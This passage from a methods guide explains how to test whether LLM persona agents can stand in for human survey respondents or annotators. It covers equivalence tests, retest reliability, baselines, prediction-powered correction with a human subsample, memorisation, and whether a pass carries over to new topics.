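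The team also needs a record of every call, including the failures. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) is a good model. Of 9,000 planned answers, 8,911 were valid, 70 were malformed, 12 failed for technical reasons, 5 were item nonresponse and 2 had invalid values. A manual review found no refusals, and the researchers did not repair any answers. All four groups of answers with a low valid rate came from one model playing older people under one version of the prompt, which the overall rate alone would not have shown.

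The team can then make five comparisons:

| Comparison | What people and agents answer | Result that counts against the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Order effect | The same options in both orders, with the letters varied separately | No effect where people have one, or an effect that follows the letter A |
| "Don't know" by education | The same question with and without that option | A rate that varies with education differently than it does among people |
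| Drift with position | The same questions early and late in a long session | No change where people change, or a change of another kind |
| Error by difficulty | Questions with a known answer | Mistakes on questions that people find easy |
| Spread | Opinion questions, compared within similar profiles | Near-unanimity where people disagree |

The standard in each row is what the people in this study did, not what satisficing theory predicts. If "don't know" answers don't vary with education among the people, they shouldn't vary with it among the agents either.

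### Retests and simple baselines

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again, so a perfect score is the wrong target for a stand-in. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1991) defines reliability as the share of the variance in recorded answers that comes from true scores. It estimates reliability for 96 attitude questions, using surveys that interviewed the same people three times. Older people and those with less schooling gave the least reliable answers.

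Reliability limits how well anything can predict an answer. If reliability is 0.61, the stable share that Ahn and colleagues found, even predictions from the true scores would have a correlation of only √0.61, or 0.78, with the recorded answers. A stand-in with a correlation of 0.28 should be compared with 0.78, not 1. The limit is lower for groups whose answers are less reliable, so a low correlation among people with little schooling may partly reflect noise in their answers.

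A stand-in can also be too consistent. When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions repeatedly, the reliability of its answers was 0.825, well above 0.61, though the two figures come from different questions. Retests also provide a baseline for the drift comparison. In the same study, about 30% of answers differed between two identical calls, so a team that found 30% of answers changing between early and late positions would have no evidence of drift.

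For patterns of error, the equivalent of a retest is to split the people into random halves and compare the halves, as Balog and Bakken did with their pupils.

The stand-in should also beat a very simple baseline. Bang and colleagues express accuracy as a number of respondents. A model is worth 20 respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as the results from 20 randomly chosen people. On their older surveys, assuming that every option is equally popular was worth 4 respondents, and copying another population's answer to the same question was worth 10. The five open models they tested were worth only 6 to 8.

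Suchecki and Florès cite Kumagae and Kaneko's comparison of whole sets of answers. All six models covered the range of real respondents less well than a program that drew each answer at random from the human percentages, ignoring any connection between questions. For order effects, a suitable baseline is the average effect measured in people on earlier questions. If a silicon sample predicts effects on new questions no better than that average, the team can use the average instead.

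### How many people an equivalence test needs

Suppose the order effect is 8 points among people and 1 point among agents, with 1,000 answers to each version in each group. Each effect has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the 7-point gap between them has a standard error of about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 1 to 13 points, so the agents are less sensitive to order than people, but the difference could be trivial or very large.

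With only 100 answers to each version in each group, the interval would have run from about −11 to 25. The team could then have reported "no significant difference" between agents and people, and collecting even less data would have made that easier.

An equivalence test avoids this by requiring evidence of similarity. The team decides beforehand on a margin, the largest gap it can tolerate, and the agents pass only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The margin should depend on the team's decision. In the earlier example, a simpler question reduced the human order effect from 8 points to 4, so an error of 4 points in the agents could hide the whole improvement. A margin of 3 points is therefore reasonable.

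With 1,000 answers per version, the 90% interval extends almost 5 points either side of the estimate, so the agents would have failed even with an observed gap of zero. For an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero, the number of answers needed for each version in each group is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · V / 0.03²,

where V is the sum of the variances of a single answer in the four cells (two versions for people and two for agents). If 36% choose the option in one version and 28% in the other, V is about 0.86 and n is about 8,200. The test then takes 16,400 people and as many agents.

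Agent answers are cheap to collect, and with enough of them, only the human half of V remains. The test then requires 8,200 people, which is still far more than most surveys interview. If the true gap is 1 point instead of zero, the number rises to about 13,400.

Asking each person many questions reduces the number of people the test needs. If each person answers 20 questions, with the order randomized separately for each, about 410 people are enough to test the average order effect. Comparing the effect between two equally sized education groups takes about four times as many, or 1,600. The agents' average can match the human average even if they are too sensitive to order on half the questions and not sensitive enough on the rest, so the team should also check whether the effects are largest on the same questions for agents and people.

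The team should settle on the model, the prompt and the margin before the test. Trying 20 prompts on the same questions would give the agents 20 chances to pass by luck, so a team that wants to compare prompts can choose the best one on half the questions and test it on the other half.

### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Equivalence to human raters is the wrong standard for a team that wants correct labels, because a model better than people would fail it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers such teams a test that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

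The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each item, it compares how well the model and the omitted rater agree with the remaining raters. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the omitted rater, and ρ_h the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. The model beats this rater if ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human raters. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for multiple comparisons.

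For example, suppose that on 100 chatbot replies the model agrees better with the remaining raters on 15, the omitted rater does so on 10, and they tie on 75. Then ρ_f is 0.90 and ρ_h is 0.85. With ε = 0.1, the test statistic is

t = (0.85 − 0.90 − 0.10) / 0.05 = −3,

and the model beats the rater. If the 15 and 10 were the other way round, t would be −1, which is not enough. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried.

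Their test works best when the same people rate all the items, but in many projects they don't. *AltRA-Test* removes this condition by repeatedly drawing a few human labels for each item, replacing one with the model's label, and measuring how agreement changes. By default, the test allows the replacement to increase disagreement by at most 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 35% of the model-dataset combinations passed with the standard prompt, and 47% passed with the best prompt for each.

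The allowance is large when people disagree a lot. The DICES panel had an alpha of 0.24, so its disagreement was 0.76 and the allowance was a tenth of that, 0.076. Replacing one label could therefore lower agreement by almost a third and still be acceptable. *AltRA-Test* recommends using the test only where agreement among people is at least 0.2, so DICES barely qualifies.

Neither test shows whether a model makes human mistakes. Both give a model a higher score for matching the answer raters have in common, so a hyper-accurate model can pass easily on a task most people get right. A model that follows the instructions scores worse when most people misread them.

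### Correcting an average with a human subsample

A team that only wants an average can use stand-ins that don't behave like people, as long as it estimates their error from a small human sample and removes it. Leaving the error uncorrected is risky. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) used GPT-3.5 to simulate Americans' ratings of social and political groups. Intervals that should have contained the true average 85% of the time did so for 3% of the ratings.

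The correction is usually called prediction-powered inference. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) explains its two terms, the average of many agent answers and the average gap between people and agents in a small matched sample.

Suppose 20% of 10,000 persona agents object to a chatbot's reply. The team then asks 500 people, of whom 30% object, while 21% of the agents built from those 500 people do. The agents are 9 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 20% + 9% = 29%. In general,

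estimate = Ȳ + λ(F − f),

where Ȳ is the human average, f the average of the matched agents and F the average of the large pool of agents. In the example λ is 1. The correction works, according to *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), because f and F have the same expected value, so any bias in the agents cancels out. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the approach to survey statistics of the 1980s and 1990s, which combined human samples with predictions from conventional models.

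The weight λ matters a great deal. With a very large pool of agents and the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − r²)σ²/n,

where r is the correlation between people's answers and those of their agents, σ² the variance of the human answers and n the number of people. At r = 0.28, the variance falls by 0.28², or about 8%. A survey of 1,000 people becomes as precise as one of 1,085. Ten extra agents per person already provide 7 of the 8 percentage points, so there is little reason to run a million.

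If the team sets λ to 1, and the agents' answers vary as much as people's, the variance is 2(1 − r)σ²/n. At r = 0.28, this is 44% higher than it would be without the agents. A weight of 1 helps only if the correlation is above 0.5. Even with the best weight, the team would need a correlation of about 0.71 to halve the number of people.

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply this approach to experiments in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treating people as the gold standard and model predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman notes that a properly tuned estimate should be at least as precise as one from the people alone. But she finds that existing demonstrations on human-subject data increase the effective sample size by at most about 15%, even with far more simulated answers than human ones. *Using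 AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) reports a similar gain for averages in a large American health survey, where the better of two prediction methods increased the effective sample size by 12.2% and narrowed confidence intervals by 5.4%.

These gains are worth having in a national survey that costs millions, but less so in a study of 200 people. For small samples, Bang and colleagues propose treating the model's estimate as a fixed number of extra respondents. Their best model adds about 23 respondents, whether the team has 20 people or 2,000. That is more than the 8 or 9 that prediction-powered inference would add to a sample of 100 at a correlation of 0.28, but less than it would add to a sample of 1,000. The figures come from different models and surveys, so the exact sample size where the advantage switches means little. But the model's bias stays in the estimate.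 Half of the best model's squared error came from the worst tenth of the questions, and the team can't easily tell whether its own question is one of them.

Bang and colleagues gained much more by putting real answers into the prompt. For a subgroup such as one age band or party, the best model alone was as informative as polling 27 people from that group. With the poll's overall result in the prompt, it was as informative as polling 163.

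A correction that improves the overall average can make estimates for some subgroups worse. Tigre and Souto cite a case in which it increased the bias for women by 58.5% while reducing it for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7%. A team that cares about a group therefore needs human answers from that group. The people who answer must also represent the target population. In Tigre and Souto's simulations, when people's decision to respond depended on the answer they would give, 95% intervals almost never contained the true value, even after correction.

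All of these methods correct an estimate without changing the agents. A team can learn from the corrected figure that 29% of people would object, but it still can't use the agents to test a filter for careless raters.

### Memorised results

A model may have been trained on text about the effect being tested. Bang and colleagues found signs of memorisation in models' answers to the General Social Survey, one of the most widely cited surveys. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on the 21 questions from that survey, but only 13 to 79 on each of six other survey programmes. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the best model was worth 49 respondents. Answers to the General Social Survey may also be easier to predict, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since the comparison included other American questions.

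This objection is strong against validating stand-ins on classic experiments but weaker against a test with new questions. A team could also include a few classic questions for comparison. If the agents show a human order effect on those but not on the new ones, they have probably learned the results of the classic experiments rather than the behaviour itself.

### The same pattern from a different process

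Agents could also match people on new questions for the wrong reasons. This may not matter for a forecast. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes forecasting from measurement and points out that one can predict an election without talking to people. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists, and he doubts that a simulated person's opinion exists.

The process does matter when a team uses agents to test a change, as with the simplified question. The best check is to make the change during the test, by shortening half of the questions or offering half of the people more money, and see whether errors fall by similar amounts among people and agents. If they fall only among people, the original match between their errors was misleading.

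Suchecki and Florès made such a change by removing the most influential attribute from the persona descriptions, one question at a time. In 13 of 15 cases, the next most influential attribute became the best predictor of the agents' answers, which comparing averages before the change would not have shown.

### Whether a pass carries over to other topics

Stand-ins that pass on one topic often fail on another. In Neumann and colleagues' study, Llama 3 met a modest standard of consistency on claims about LGBTQ people with all four prompts, but did not meet it on abortion with any of them. Bang and colleagues' best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on surveys from Africa and Latin America and on a worldwide set of questions. Hullman explains that even errors that are small on average can distort the result if they are related to something the researcher is studying, such as age or education.

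*Task Exchangeability* partly gets around this problem. It uses questions that both people and a model have answered to estimate how wrong the model is likely to be on a question that only the model has answered. The new question must be the same kind as the old ones, which is plausible for another rating of a political group but much less so for the first question about a new kind of chatbot.

Tigre and Souto therefore tie each result to a family of questions, a model version, a prompt, a population and a date. Recruiting the 410 people in the earlier example could be worthwhile for a team that tests many versions of one questionnaire with the same model. A team that changes the topic or the model every month would have to recruit them again each time, and might do better to show those people the new questionnaire.
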